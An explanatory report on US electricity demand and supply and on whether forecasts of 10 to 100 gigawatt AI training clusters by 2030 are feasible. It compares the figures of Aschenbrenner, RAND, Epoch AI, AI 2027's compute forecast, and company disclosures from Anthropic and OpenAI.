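# Multi-gigawatt AI training clusters and the growth of US electricity supply

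## US electricity in numbers, and two decades of flat demand

A training run, the computation that produces a large artificial intelligence (AI) model, lasts weeks to months. It takes place on a training cluster, a very large set of specialized chips that work together at one site or several linked sites. Both the chips and their cooling need electricity. In some forecasts, a single cluster draws 10 to 100 gigawatts by about 2030. The whole United States used an average of about 480 gigawatts in 2025, after two decades of nearly flat demand.

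Whether anyone could power such a cluster depends on how fast the country's electricity supply can grow. People debating this often compare figures that measure different things, such as the most power a site could draw at one moment and the energy a country uses in a year.

### Gigawatts and terawatt-hours

A gigawatt (GW) measures how fast a plant supplies electricity or a customer uses it. One GW is a billion watts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. A terawatt-hour (TWh) measures the total energy supplied or used over a period. A year has 8,760 hours, so a customer that draws a constant 1 GW uses 8,760 gigawatt-hours, or 8.76 TWh, in a year. A constant 10 GW uses 87.6 TWh, and 100 GW uses 876 TWh.

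The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistics agency of the US Department of Energy, mostly reports electricity in kilowatt-hours, a billion of which make 1 TWh. EIA's *Use of electricity* gives total US consumption in 2025 as 4.20 trillion kilowatt-hours, or 4,200 TWh, the highest on record. Dividing a year's energy in TWh by 8.76 gives the average draw in GW, which for 2025 was about 480 GW.

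Two other totals are also called "US electricity". Power plants generated 4,429 TWh, according to EIA's *Electricity generation, capacity, and sales in the United States*, which is more than customers consumed because power lines lose some energy as heat. Retail sales were lower than consumption, at 4,058 TWh, because some factories and other sites make their own power instead of buying it. The largest of the three totals is 9% above the smallest. That difference is too small to settle any argument about a 100 GW cluster, but it can distort a growth rate if someone takes the first year from one series and the last year from another.

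### Why capacity is more than twice average output

Installed capacity is the most power that all plants could produce at one moment. EIA counts 1,281 GW at the end of 2025 in plants of at least 1 megawatt (MW, a thousandth of a gigawatt), plus about 60 GW of small solar systems, mostly on rooftops. The larger plants generated 4,429 TWh over the year, an average of 506 GW, or 39% of their capacity.

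Variation in demand explains part of the gap. Grid operators have to match supply to demand at every moment, so the system needs enough plants for the hottest summer afternoon, and many of those plants stand idle in mild weather. *The AI Power Surge*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, puts US peak demand in 2024 at 745 GW, about 50% above average demand.

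The rest comes from the plants themselves. A plant's capacity factor is the ratio of its actual output to its maximum possible output. By EIA's rule of thumb, plants with a factor of 70% or more serve the constant base load, while those under 15% are peaking plants, which often run for only a few hours a day. In 2025, nuclear plants supplied 18% of generation from 7.7% of capacity. That works out to an average of about 91 GW from 99 GW of capacity, a factor above 90%. Large solar farms averaged about 34 GW from 151 GW, or 22%, because they produce no power at night. The energy supplied by a gigawatt of new capacity therefore depends heavily on the type of plant.

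The same cluster can look small or large depending on which national figure one divides by:

| Constant draw | Energy in a year | Share of installed capacity (1,281 GW) | Share of 2024 peak demand (745 GW) | Share of average generation (506 GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GW | 8.76 TWh | 0.08% | 0.13% | 0.2% |
| 10 GW | 87.6 TWh | 0.8% | 1.3% | 2.0% |
| 100 GW | 876 TWh | 7.8% | 13.4% | 19.8% |

The last column is usually the fairest one to use for a training cluster. CSIS notes that data centers try to run around the clock and near full capacity because the equipment is expensive, so they need energy at night in April as well as in August. The peak column also matters, because the grid has to supply both the cluster and everyone's air conditioning during the hottest hour of the year.

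Only some of the 775 GW between average output and capacity is usable, partly because solar panels produce nothing at night. EIA's *Fossil generation could rise with faster-than-expected growth in data center power demand* (2026) models how much. It raised demand growth in 2026 and 2027 to 1.5 times the agency's forecast in regions with heavy data-center development, added one percentage point elsewhere, and allowed no extra power plants. Existing gas plants met most of the additional demand. Their yearly output rose by 123 TWh over the two years, compared with 29 TWh in the baseline. The extra 94 TWh equals 10.7 GW of average output, roughly enough for one 10 GW cluster, though it comes from plants scattered across the country. Wholesale prices in Texas, whose grid has few links to its neighbors, were 79% higher in 2027 than in the baseline. At the other main trading hubs, the increase averaged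 only $2.10 per megawatt-hour, on a base of $48.

### Three power figures for one site

A single data center also has more than one power figure, and an announcement may not make clear which one it means.

At a hypothetical site, the chips, servers and network gear draw up to 1,000 MW, which is the IT power. Cooling and electrical losses add 20%, so the site's maximum draw, or facility power, is 1,200 MW. The developer wants a margin and room for another building later, so it asks the grid company to be able to deliver up to 1,500 MW, which is the interconnection capacity. Over the year, some chips are idle between jobs, some break, and one hall is still being filled with equipment, so the site draws 900 MW on average and uses 7.9 TWh. A forecaster who multiplied the interconnection capacity by the 8,760 hours in a year would get 13.1 TWh, which is two-thirds too high. Using the IT power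 as the site's maximum draw would underestimate that draw by a sixth.

According to *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026), from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body for the power industry, a new data center takes several years to build up to its full load, and the most it ever draws usually falls well short of the maximum announced for it. The gap between the two differs from site to site.

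### From doubling every decade to standing still

In 1950 the United States used 291 TWh of electricity, about 7% of what it uses now. Consumption reached 688 TWh in 1960 and 1,392 TWh in 1970, according to EIA's *Monthly Energy Review* (2018). It grew 9.0% a year in the 1950s and 7.3% a year in the 1960s, at least doubling in each decade. Koomey, in *Our latest summary and graphs about US energy, electricity, and GDP*, notes that electricity use grew faster than the economy in those years because the economy was electrifying. Total energy use and economic output rose so closely together that observers of the time called the link "ironclad", but the oil shocks of the 1970s broke it.

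After that, growth in electricity use slowed. EIA's *Monthly Energy Review* (2012) puts consumption at 2,094 TWh in 1980 and 2,837 TWh in 1990, so growth fell to 4.2% a year in the 1970s and 3.1% in the 1980s. The 1980s rate is 2.6% excluding power that factories and other sites generated for themselves, which the 1990 total includes but the 1980 total does not. From 1990 to the mid-2000s, growth was closer to 2% a year.

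The early slowdown looks larger in percentages than in terawatt-hours. The country added about 700 TWh in the 1960s and about 700 TWh again in the 1970s, so the percentage rate fell because the base had grown. A single cluster drawing 100 GW all year, the scale of the largest forecasts, would use 876 TWh, more than the national increase in either decade.

Then growth nearly stopped. EIA measured it at 0.1% a year between 2005 and 2019, using net energy for load, the energy a grid needs to serve its customers, including line losses. National consumption has fallen in only 12 years since 1950, nine of them after 2007.

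The population and the economy kept growing while electricity demand stayed flat. EIA's *After more than a decade of little change* (2025) attributes the flat demand to more efficient equipment and a shift from manufacturing toward services, which tend to use less energy. Lighting, for example, was once the largest use of electricity in commercial buildings, but its share shrank as lighting equipment improved, while the share of computers and office equipment rose until it was the largest. EIA does not say how much each cause contributed. This would be useful to know because efficiency can keep improving, whereas closing a steel mill reduces demand only once.

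### Growth since 2020, and the outlook to 2027

Demand has been rising again since 2020. The retail sales below come from EIA's *Electric Power Monthly* (2026), and the growth rates and average draws are calculated from them.

| Year | Retail sales (TWh) | Change on year before | Average draw (GW) | Commercial sector (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 3,811 | −1.2% | 435 | 1,361 |
| 2020 | 3,718 | −2.5% | 423 | 1,287 |
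| 2021 | 3,806 | +2.4% | 434 | 1,328 |
| 2022 | 3,927 | +3.2% | 448 | 1,391 |
| 2023 | 3,874 | −1.3% | 442 | 1,408 |
| 2024 | 3,975 | +2.6% | 453 | 1,451 |
| 2025 | 4,058 | +2.1% | 463 | 1,493 |

How strong the revival looks depends on the starting year. EIA usually cites growth of 1.7% a year from 2020 to 2025, but the pandemic made 2020 an unusually low base. From 2019, sales grew by about 1% a year, which is still faster than in the flat years. The last two years are better evidence of a change, because sales rose by more than 2% in each year even though the rebound was over.

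The fall in 2023 came from households, whose purchases dropped by 59 TWh, more than the whole national decline. Commercial sales kept rising. Household use largely follows the weather, so a single year's national total can overstate or understate the trend, and commercial sales are a steadier guide. The commercial sector, which includes data centers, shops, offices and hospitals, accounts for 133 of the 247 TWh that the country added between 2019 and 2025. EPRI estimates that data centers used 177 to 192 TWh in 2024, and EIA regards them as the driver of the recent growth.

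US electricity sales rose by 83 TWh in 2025, a larger absolute increase than in an average year of the 1960s, when consumption grew by about 70 TWh. Spread over the year, 83 TWh is 9.4 GW, slightly less than one 10 GW cluster would use if it ran continuously.

EIA expects roughly the same pace to continue. The November edition of its *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) forecasts that total generation will rise from 4,425 TWh in 2025 to 4,539 TWh in 2026 (up 2.6%) and 4,595 TWh in 2027 (up 1.2%). Enerdata's *US electricity consumption is expected to rise by 2%/year* (2026) reports that EIA's October forecast had consumption growing 2.2% in 2026 and 1.6% in 2027, adding about 10 GW and then 8 GW of average draw. Commercial use grows fastest in 2026, by 3.7%, and then by 2.8% in 2027. Industrial growth picks up from 1.2% to 2.7%. EIA attributes the slower overall growth in 2027 to households,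 because it assumes a milder summer.

The 2026 figure also depends on the weather. In the first half of the year, retail sales were only 1.2% higher than in the same months of 2025, with commercial sales up 3.3% and residential sales slightly down. Sales have to grow by about 3% in the second half to reach 2.2% for the full year. A hot summer helped, with generation in August 6.8% higher than a year earlier, according to EIA's *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026).

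EIA also lowered its Texas forecast slightly after Texas Governor Greg Abbott announced a pause on new data center development on August 3. Oil & Gas Watch's *AI demand expected to drive U.S. power use to record highs* (2026) reported that, even after this cut, EIA expected national use of 4,391 TWh in 2027, 2.9% more than in 2026. By October, EIA had lowered its growth forecast for 2027 to 1.6%. Its forecast of total use that year had fallen by only about 35 TWh, because it had also raised its estimate for 2026.

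Growth also varies widely by region, which a national average near 2% can hide. In February, before the pause, EIA expected demand to rise by 10% a year through 2027 on the main Texas grid and by 3% a year on PJM, the grid that covers all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois.

The baseline case of EIA's 2026 long-term projection has US electricity demand growing by about 2% a year until 2050. Starting from an average draw of 480 GW, five years of growth at that rate would add about 50 GW across all uses in the country, half of what a single 100 GW cluster would need in 2030.

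### What flat demand left behind

CSIS argues that the power sector's business practices, policies and regulations have been adapting to slower growth since the mid-1970s, and that growth over the past two decades was effectively zero. The industry still replaced much of its fleet, but it had little practice adding plants on top of the old ones to serve new customers. Between 1990 and 2025, natural gas rose from 17% to 40% of US capacity and coal fell from 42% to about 14%, while wind and solar rose from 4% in 2010 to about a quarter. Replacing coal plants with wind and solar farms raises installed capacity faster than it raises the energy generated, which is one reason capacity is now so far above average output.

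*Growing the U.S. Electricity System*, a University of Houston white paper (Bean, 2026), reports that 70% of power transformers and 70% of transmission lines are at least 25 years old, and that 60% of circuit breakers are at least 30. Utilities will have to replace much of this equipment even if no new data centers open, so the replacements compete with grid expansion for the same factories and crews.

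Those factories are already behind on orders. CSIS describes multi-year backorders for transformers and gas turbines. Bean puts the average wait for a gas turbine in 2025 at around five years, and expects prices to reach $600 per kilowatt by 2027, triple their 2019 level. Flat demand is a plausible cause of the backlog, though neither source measures the link. Manufacturers that saw years of replacement orders had no reason to pay for production lines that would sit idle, and they may well hesitate to build them now for a boom that could pass.

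The system's owners sized it for rare peaks, and Bean notes that on average less than half of its capacity is in use over the year. A new customer who uses power where and when there is spare capacity brings in revenue without requiring much new equipment. That spreads the fixed costs over more sales and pushes rates down for everyone else. A customer who adds to the peak requires much more new equipment, which pushes rates up.

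Planning habits may have changed the most. Around 2022, utilities expected their combined peak demand to rise by 24 GW over the following five years. Three years later, the five-year forecast was 166 GW, according to Bean, citing the consultancy Grid Strategies, and data centers made up about 90 GW of the increase. Planners used to forecast gradual changes in demand from millions of small customers, plus a few industrial plants. The ten largest loads are now all data centers, at 500 to 1,400 MW each, while the ten largest other loads draw between 200 and 500 MW each. With customers that large, a forecast depends on whether particular projects go ahead, and two decades of flat demand gave utilities little practice in judging which ones will.

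## The case for clusters of 10 to 100 gigawatts by about 2030

The 100 GW figure comes from *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. Its chapter *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* estimates what the largest AI clusters will cost and how much power they will draw. The argument is mostly economic. Each tenfold increase in spending has so far seemed to pay for itself, so companies will keep building larger clusters until they reach a physical limit. Aschenbrenner considers power the most likely limit, and thinks the United States can build enough of it if it chooses to.

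### Ten times larger every two years

Aschenbrenner starts with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. He estimates that it grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, or tenfold every two years. He measures clusters in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one H100, Nvidia's main AI chip at the time.

| Year | H100-equivalents in the largest cluster | Cost | Power |
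|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 MW |
| 2024 | 100,000 | billions | 100 MW |
| 2026 | 1 million | tens of billions | 1 GW |
| 2028 | 10 million | hundreds of billions | 10 GW |
| 2030 | 100 million | over $1 trillion | 100 GW |

The 2022 row is an estimate of the cluster that trained OpenAI's GPT-4, and the later rows are multiples of it. Aschenbrenner calls them rough back-of-the-envelope numbers. He assumes 1 kilowatt of power per H100-equivalent in every row. The H100 chip draws 700 watts, and the research firm SemiAnalysis put the total at about 1,400 watts with cooling, networking and storage, so 1 kilowatt already allows for some improvement in efficiency. He assumes no further improvement after that, which substantially affects the power estimate for 2030.

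His claim that a 100 GW cluster would need more than 20% of US electricity is correct as he calculated it. He assumes the cluster runs at full power all year and divides its consumption by annual US production of about 4,250 TWh, which gives 20.6%. The share falls to 19.1% if EIA's forecast of 2027 generation is used instead.

Aschenbrenner expects a cluster costing around $100 billion or less, which is closer to the 10 GW row, to be enough for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The trillion-dollar cluster in the bottom row is for what comes after AGI, or for reaching AGI if that turns out to be harder than he expects.

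### Who pays

The chapter projects that total AI investment will pass $1 trillion a year by 2027. A separate table projects worldwide AI investment of $2 trillion in 2028 and $8 trillion in 2030.

Aschenbrenner argues that AI revenue could justify spending on these clusters. OpenAI's annualized revenue doubled from $1 billion to $2 billion in the six months to February 2024. If that pace held, he estimated, a company such as Google or Microsoft could be earning $100 billion a year from AI by about the middle of 2026. He notes that a third of Microsoft Office's 350 million paying subscribers would be enough if each paid $100 a month for AI. He is less sure about returns beyond that point. He expects them "if we are truly on the path to AGI", because the world's white-collar workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year. If the returns fall short, he thinks the government might pay for the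 clusters for national security reasons.

His historical precedents support the early years better than the late ones. A trillion dollars is about 3% of annual US economic output. British investors put a larger share into railways between 1841 and 1850, a cumulative 40% of a year's output, or around 4% a year. But $8 trillion is close to 30% of US output when he wrote. Spreading the spending across the world would reduce the burden on the US, but the only examples on his list at that scale are wartime borrowing and China's total investment.

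### The natural gas argument

Situational Awareness proposes powering the clusters with natural gas. The Marcellus and Utica shale fields around Pennsylvania were producing about 36 billion cubic feet a day. Aschenbrenner estimates that this could run almost 150 GW of ordinary generators, or 250 GW of combined-cycle plants, which capture the exhaust heat to make more power. A 100 GW cluster would need about 1,200 new wells, which 40 rigs could drill in ten months at three wells per rig each month.

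The drilling numbers are a little optimistic. At his rate of 0.01 billion cubic feet a day per well, 1,200 wells would supply about 83 GW of combined-cycle plants. He adds in a footnote that one rig could then replace the wells as they ran down, but with 20 billion cubic feet in each well, it would take about six rigs. Neither correction does much to weaken the argument that the country has enough gas, since the Marcellus had about 80 rigs in 2019.

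Turning the fuel into electricity is harder, as Aschenbrenner acknowledges. He estimates that 100 GW of gas plants would cost $100 billion, or $1,000 per kilowatt, and take about two years to build. By 2025 the wait for a turbine alone was around five years, according to Bean. Costs also look higher than he estimated. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*, reports a $33 billion power plant for an Ohio site with at least 10 GW of new energy supply. If that plant alone provides 10 GW, it costs $3,300 per kilowatt.

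A later essay, *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, makes a good case that AI companies could pay double for turbines with little effect on the total cost of a data center, because power generation is only about 7% of it. The essay also puts the expected sales of the three largest turbine makers at roughly 100 GW over five years, so a single 100 GW cluster would need every turbine they expect to sell in that time. High prices give the makers a reason to expand, but new factories take years to build.

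### AI 2027 counts chips

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superhuman by the end of 2027. Its supplement on computing, *Compute Forecast* (Dean 2025), bases its power figures instead on how many chips the world can make. Dean expects chip efficiency to improve by a factor of 1.35 a year and production to grow by a factor of 1.65. The limits on production are high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory to processor. Together, these gains would raise the world's stock of AI chips from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027.

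Dean then multiplies the number of H100-equivalents by the power each one draws, which falls from 1 kilowatt in 2024 to 550 watts in 2027. At 550 watts, 100 million would draw 55 GW. Dean's total is higher, at 62 GW, probably because older and less efficient chips are still running. About 50 GW of that is in the United States, and the leading company uses about 10 GW.

The forecast describes the 50 GW as around 3.5% of US power capacity, and the leading company's 10 GW as 0.8%. These are shares of 1.35 terawatts (1,350 GW) of projected installed capacity, not of average output. Drawing 50 GW all year would use 438 TWh, which is 9.9% of US generation in 2025 and 9.5% of EIA's forecast for 2027. On the same basis, the leading company's share would be 2%. Reading 3.5% as AI's share of the country's electricity would therefore understate it by almost a factor of three.

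Even in this scenario, no training run comes near 10 GW. By late 2027 the leading company uses only 20% of its computing capacity, or about 2 GW, for training runs, and more for experiments and generating training data. That split is much less certain than the chip totals. Dean calls the section it comes from "a best guess not an informed forecast", whereas the sections on chip production and ownership are based on public information about the industry.

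### RAND's 327 GW is for the world

In January 2025, the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, published a similar extrapolation by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, *How Much Power Will AI Systems Need?* (2025). It estimates that AI data centers would need 68 GW by 2027 and 327 GW by 2030 if chip supply kept growing exponentially. From a starting point of about 21 GW in 2025, given in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), demand would grow by a factor of about 1.7 each year.

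RAND's totals, including 327 GW by 2030, cover all AI data centers worldwide. Its estimates for a single site are far smaller. TweakTown's *Future AI data center capacity could require 10 gigawatts by 2025* gives them as up to 1 GW in 2028 and 8 GW in 2030, if training compute keeps growing at its recent rate. The 2030 estimate is less than a tenth of the power of a 100 GW cluster, though readers could easily mistake the 327 GW total for support for one.

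RAND's projection of 68 GW for 2027 is close to Dean's 62 GW, but the agreement is weaker confirmation than two fully independent projections would provide. Both depend on continued growth in chip supply, and Dean thanks Pilz, an author of the RAND report, in the acknowledgments.

### What the companies have said they need

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has given the most specific forecasts for single training runs. In *Build AI in America*, a July 2025 report addressed to the federal government, it expected to use a 2 GW data center for one training run in 2027 and a 5 GW data center for one in 2028. A handful of US competitors with similar needs would bring the total for frontier training to 20 to 25 GW. Anthropic estimated that all AI in the country, including the data centers that answer users' requests, would need at least 50 GW by 2028.

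Anthropic based the 50 GW figure on outside forecasts, including RAND's 117 GW worldwide for 2028, and on the US share of the world's data-center power use, which is almost half. The figure is also partly a goal, because the company thinks the country needs that much to stay ahead. In a later pledge to cover the electricity price increases its data centers cause, Anthropic wrote that the 50 GW would be needed "over the next several years", without mentioning 2028, and that training one model would "soon require gigawatts".

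Three sources put the power for US AI at about 50 GW, but in different years. Dean gives 2027 and Anthropic's report gives 2028. An August 2025 estimate by EPRI and the research group Epoch AI, as described by S&P Global, has it rising from 5 GW at the time to more than 50 GW by 2030.

The figures for OpenAI's planned data centers date from different times and cover different things. In 2024 the head of the power company Constellation said he had heard that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was talking about five to seven data centers of 5 GW each, or 25 to 35 GW across several sites (quoted in the forum post *New Bloomberg article on data center buildouts pitched to the US government*). In January 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on 10 GW of data centers. By October it had nearly 7 GW planned at six sites, according to Lehane (2025), a letter from OpenAI's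 head of global affairs to the White House.

The same letter asked the government to aim for 100 GW of new energy capacity every year. This target covers the whole economy, including replacements for plants that close, whereas Aschenbrenner's 100 GW is for a single cluster. The United States added 51 GW in 2024. If the new plants ran as much as today's fleet does on average, 100 GW of capacity would produce an average of about 39 GW.

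In August 2026 OpenAI signed a lease on a campus about the size Aschenbrenner projected for a 2028 cluster. OpenAI (2026) puts its IT power at approximately 8 GW, and cooling and electrical losses would bring the site's total draw above that. However, construction runs through 2032, and Deutscher reports that the first 800 MW should start operating in 2028. OpenAI has not said that the whole campus will be used for a single training run.

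Both companies have also given investors dollar figures, which have risen. OpenAI told investors in February 2026 to expect about $600 billion of computing costs by 2030. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) reports that a company presentation from July had $856 billion for computing and infrastructure, but cautions that the two categories may not match. Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing disclosed commitments of $542 billion to $567 billion, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Two weeks later, an amended filing listed $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, some running to 2045. *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that $451.6 billion of that falls before the end of 2030.

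The dollar figures are better evidence than the gigawatt figures in the letters to government, because a company loses money on a signed contract if the demand never comes. In the letters, both companies were asking for faster permits and more power plants, and a large number helps such a request.

### One cluster, one company, all AI

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from comparing forecasts of different things. The table lists the main forecasts, and its last column compares each with average US generation in 2025 (506 GW), assuming full draw all year.

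| What the figure covers | Forecast | Year | GW | Compared with average US generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One training run | Anthropic | 2028 | 5 | 1.0% |
| One location | RAND | 2030 | 8 | 1.6% |
| One cluster | Aschenbrenner | 2028 | 10 | 2.0% |
| One cluster | Aschenbrenner | 2030 | 100 | 19.8% |
| One company, all uses | Dean | 2027 | 10 | 2.0% |
| All frontier training in the US | Anthropic | 2028 | 20–25 | 4–5% |
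| All AI in the US | Dean | 2027 | 50 | 9.9% |
| All AI in the US | Anthropic | 2028 | at least 50 | at least 9.9% |
| All AI worldwide | Dean | 2027 | 62 | 12% |
| All AI worldwide | RAND | 2030 | 327 | 65% |
| All AI worldwide | Aschenbrenner | 2030 | about 485 | 96% |

Aschenbrenner's 100 GW cluster for 2030 is ten times the size of the next largest cluster in the table. It would draw twice the power that Dean and Anthropic expect all US AI to use two or three years earlier. His 10 GW figure for 2028 is closer to other forecasts, at twice Anthropic's figure for the same year and close to RAND's for 2030. Several forecasters therefore come near the low end of "10 to 100 gigawatts by about 2030", but only Aschenbrenner predicts the high end.

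### Where the 100 GW comes from

The growth of training compute up to 2024 and the chip shipments behind Dean's and RAND's totals are both measured trends. Extending either trend to 2030 is uncertain, but there is past data to support it. The 100 GW figure depends on two further steps that have weaker support.

Aschenbrenner's estimate assumes a constant 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent. Dean cites an Epoch AI trend in which chips do 1.26 times as much work per watt each year, which compounds to a factor of four between 2024 and 2030. At that rate, Aschenbrenner's cluster of 100 million H100-equivalents would draw 25 GW instead of 100 GW. Epoch AI's lower projection of 4 to 16 GW for the largest training run in 2030 also assumes fewer chips, about 20 million H100-equivalents according to Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?*.

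The other is the price. Aschenbrenner's 2022 cluster cost $500 million for 10 MW, or $50 billion per gigawatt, while his 2030 cluster costs $1 trillion for 100 GW, or $10 billion per gigawatt. The price falls because he assumes that computing gets cheaper every year but not more energy-efficient. Actual plans have stayed near the old price. Stargate's $500 billion for 10 GW is also $50 billion per gigawatt, and at that rate $1 trillion buys 20 GW. Other estimates are lower. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports a projection of $200 billion for a 9 GW system, and the forum post on OpenAI's pitch uses $4 billion for 150 MW. At those prices, $1 trillion buys 45 GW and 37 GW respectively.

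Even if every other assumption in the table is right, it seems the 2030 row should have listed a trillion-dollar cluster with 100 million H100-equivalents drawing 25 GW. That would fix both problems, and the cluster would cost $40 billion per gigawatt, roughly what companies are planning to pay.

Aschenbrenner anticipated the point about efficiency, writing that if chips did more per watt, he would expect developers to use the same power and get more computing. They might, but they would then be buying 400 million H100-equivalents, and at $50 billion per gigawatt, a single 100 GW cluster would cost $5 trillion.

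### Whether the money has followed

AI revenue has grown fast enough to keep the smaller version of this view plausible. Dean expected the leading company to earn $45 billion in 2026. Forlini reports that Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter, a rate of $46 billion a year, and spent $5.6 billion on computing. OpenAI expected roughly $36 billion for the year. Neither was near the $100 billion that Aschenbrenner had extrapolated for a large technology company by mid-2026, though the companies he had in mind have more customers.

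The plans now depend on revenue that does not exist yet. OpenAI projects revenue of $350 billion in 2030, almost ten times this year's figure, and expects to spend a total of $278 billion more than it takes in until then. Anthropic has $70.7 billion of obligations due in the year from October 2026, about 1.5 times its annualized second-quarter revenue.

Some of the outside money also comes from the companies selling the computing. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment in February, including $80 billion from Amazon and Nvidia. Suppliers can keep a boom going for a while by funding their customers, but their investment is weak evidence of what users will eventually pay.

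Even if all the revenue arrives, current plans are too small for a $5 trillion cluster. OpenAI's $856 billion and Anthropic's $451.6 billion total about $1.3 trillion through 2030, which covers both training and serving users at all of their sites. At $50 billion per gigawatt, that would build 26 GW. The conversion is rough because both companies rent much of their computing and pay for it over many years.

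The remaining possible backer is the government. Aschenbrenner wrote that the trillion-dollar cluster might take a national consortium, and that the real barriers to building its power supply are permits, utility regulation and climate commitments. The federal government is involved in OpenAI's Ohio campus through the Department of Energy, but the largest reported guarantee there comes from a private company, Nvidia. According to the *Wall Street Journal* report that Deutscher cites, Nvidia has agreed to cover up to $105 billion of the developer's losses if OpenAI pulls out, no other tenant is found and the site has to be sold. Nvidia can do that for one campus to which it is selling chips, but nobody has yet offered similar guarantees for ten campuses.

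## Why trend extrapolation gives several gigawatts for one training run

Aschenbrenner reached 100 GW by extending the growth of training compute to 2030 while holding power at 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI extends much the same trend but also accounts for more energy-efficient chips and longer training runs, both of which reduce the power a run needs. In a study published in August 2024, it forecast that the largest run in 2030 would need about 6 GW. In a paper published a year later, it forecast 4 to 16 GW.

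### Dividing compute by efficiency and time

The FLOP in a training run equal the cluster's power, times the FLOP it performs per unit of energy, times the length of the run. Rearranging gives the power:

power = compute ÷ (efficiency × duration)

The same division works for growth rates. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), which Epoch AI researchers prepared under contract, gives an example with rates close to historical ones. In it, training compute grows fourfold each year, runs get 26% longer and hardware gets 40% more efficient, so power grows each year by a factor of 4 ÷ (1.26 × 1.4), or 2.27. After five years, the largest run uses about 1,000 times as much compute but only 60 times as much power.

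This is the power developers would want if the trends continued. Whether anyone could supply it is a separate question.

### From 27 megawatts to 6 gigawatts

The 2024 study starts with Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100 chips over 72 days. Servers, networking, cooling and electrical losses raise the power per chip from 700 to 1,700 watts, so the cluster's facility power was 16,000 × 1,700 watts, or 27 MW. Epoch AI then scaled up this figure to project the power needed for a training run in 2030.

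| Change by 2030 | Effect on power | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Compute rises from 4 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP | × 5,000 | Growth of about 4 times a year |
| Chips do more per watt | ÷ 4 | Growth of 1.28 times a year since 2010 |
| Training moves from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers | ÷ 2 | The H100's speed in each format |
| Runs last longer | ÷ 3 | Growth of 20% a year since 2010 |
| All of these together | × 208 | 5,000 ÷ 24 |

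Multiplying 27 MW by 208 gives 5.7 GW, which Epoch AI rounds to 6 GW. Tripling Llama's 72 days gives a run of 216 days. Running at full power for that long, the cluster would use 29 TWh, or 0.7% of US generation in 2025. Its owner would then use the chips for other work, so the cluster would use about 50 TWh over a whole year, or 1.1% of 2025 generation.

The evidence for the three power-saving factors varies. Chip efficiency had improved steadily for 14 years. The switch to 8-bit numbers is a one-time change. An H100 performs twice as many operations per second with these shorter, less exact numbers, but EPRI warns that real training runs may not get the full benefit. Developers choose how long a run lasts. If runs stayed at 72 days, the 2030 run would need 17 GW.

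### Why power ranked as the tightest constraint

Epoch AI also asked what could stop training compute from growing fourfold a year until 2030. It estimated the largest run that power, chips, data and latency would each allow. The last column compares these limits with the 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP run that the trend predicts.

| Constraint | Largest possible run in 2030 (FLOP) | Multiple of the on-trend run |
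|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ | 0.05 to 1.5 |
| Power across linked sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 0.1 to 10 |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 0.5 to 25 |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 0.3 to 1,000 |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | 15 to 500 |

The estimate for linked sites assumes one developer could obtain 2 to 45 GW across the country. In the central estimate, chip supply was enough for a training run 4.5 times the on-trend size, after accounting for competition between companies and the chips used to answer users' requests.

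Estimates of the limit set by data have the widest range. The largest known training sets held about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and the indexed web holds roughly 500 trillion, over 30 times as many. A model should grow in proportion to its data, so 30 times the data supports about 900 times the compute. That would still be less than half the compute of the on-trend run. Images, video and audio could raise the limit well above the trend, but nobody knows how much text a second of video is worth.

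Latency, the delay as signals pass between chips, limits how large a training run can be, but that limit is far above anything the trend reaches by 2030. A model learns from its data in batches, one after another, and each batch has to pass through every layer. Larger models have more layers, so each batch takes longer and only a limited number fit into a few months.

Power came out as the tightest constraint partly because Epoch AI made what it called a conservative assumption, that the supply to data centers would grow no faster than utilities and independent analysts were forecasting. Epoch AI also judged power easier to expand than chip production, since the energy industry is less concentrated and could probably add 100 GW with three to five years' notice. Even if developers had to pay for the plants, power would add only about 40% to the cost of the chips in 2030. The ranking therefore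 applies if nobody makes an unusual effort to expand the power supply, and a developer that ordered power plants early enough might run short of chips first.

The range of 1 to 5 GW for one campus comes from plans and precedents. At the low end, Amazon had a contract for up to 960 MW from a nuclear plant next to its Pennsylvania campus. At the high end, OpenAI and Microsoft were reportedly considering a campus of up to 5 GW. The chief executive of NextEra, the largest US utility company, said sites for 1 GW existed but a 5 GW site would be hard to find.

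Epoch AI doubted that a campus could get much more than 3 GW from an adjacent power plant by 2030. At least 27 US plants were larger than 2.5 GW, but long-term contracts probably covered much of their output, and the most recent plants above 3 GW had taken about five years to build. A larger campus would have to draw on the regional grid. In Northern Virginia, the largest data-center hub in the country, nearly 300 data centers shared about 5 GW of peak capacity. Epoch AI expected that capacity to reach about 10 GW by 2030, so it thought a single campus was unlikely to exceed 10 GW.

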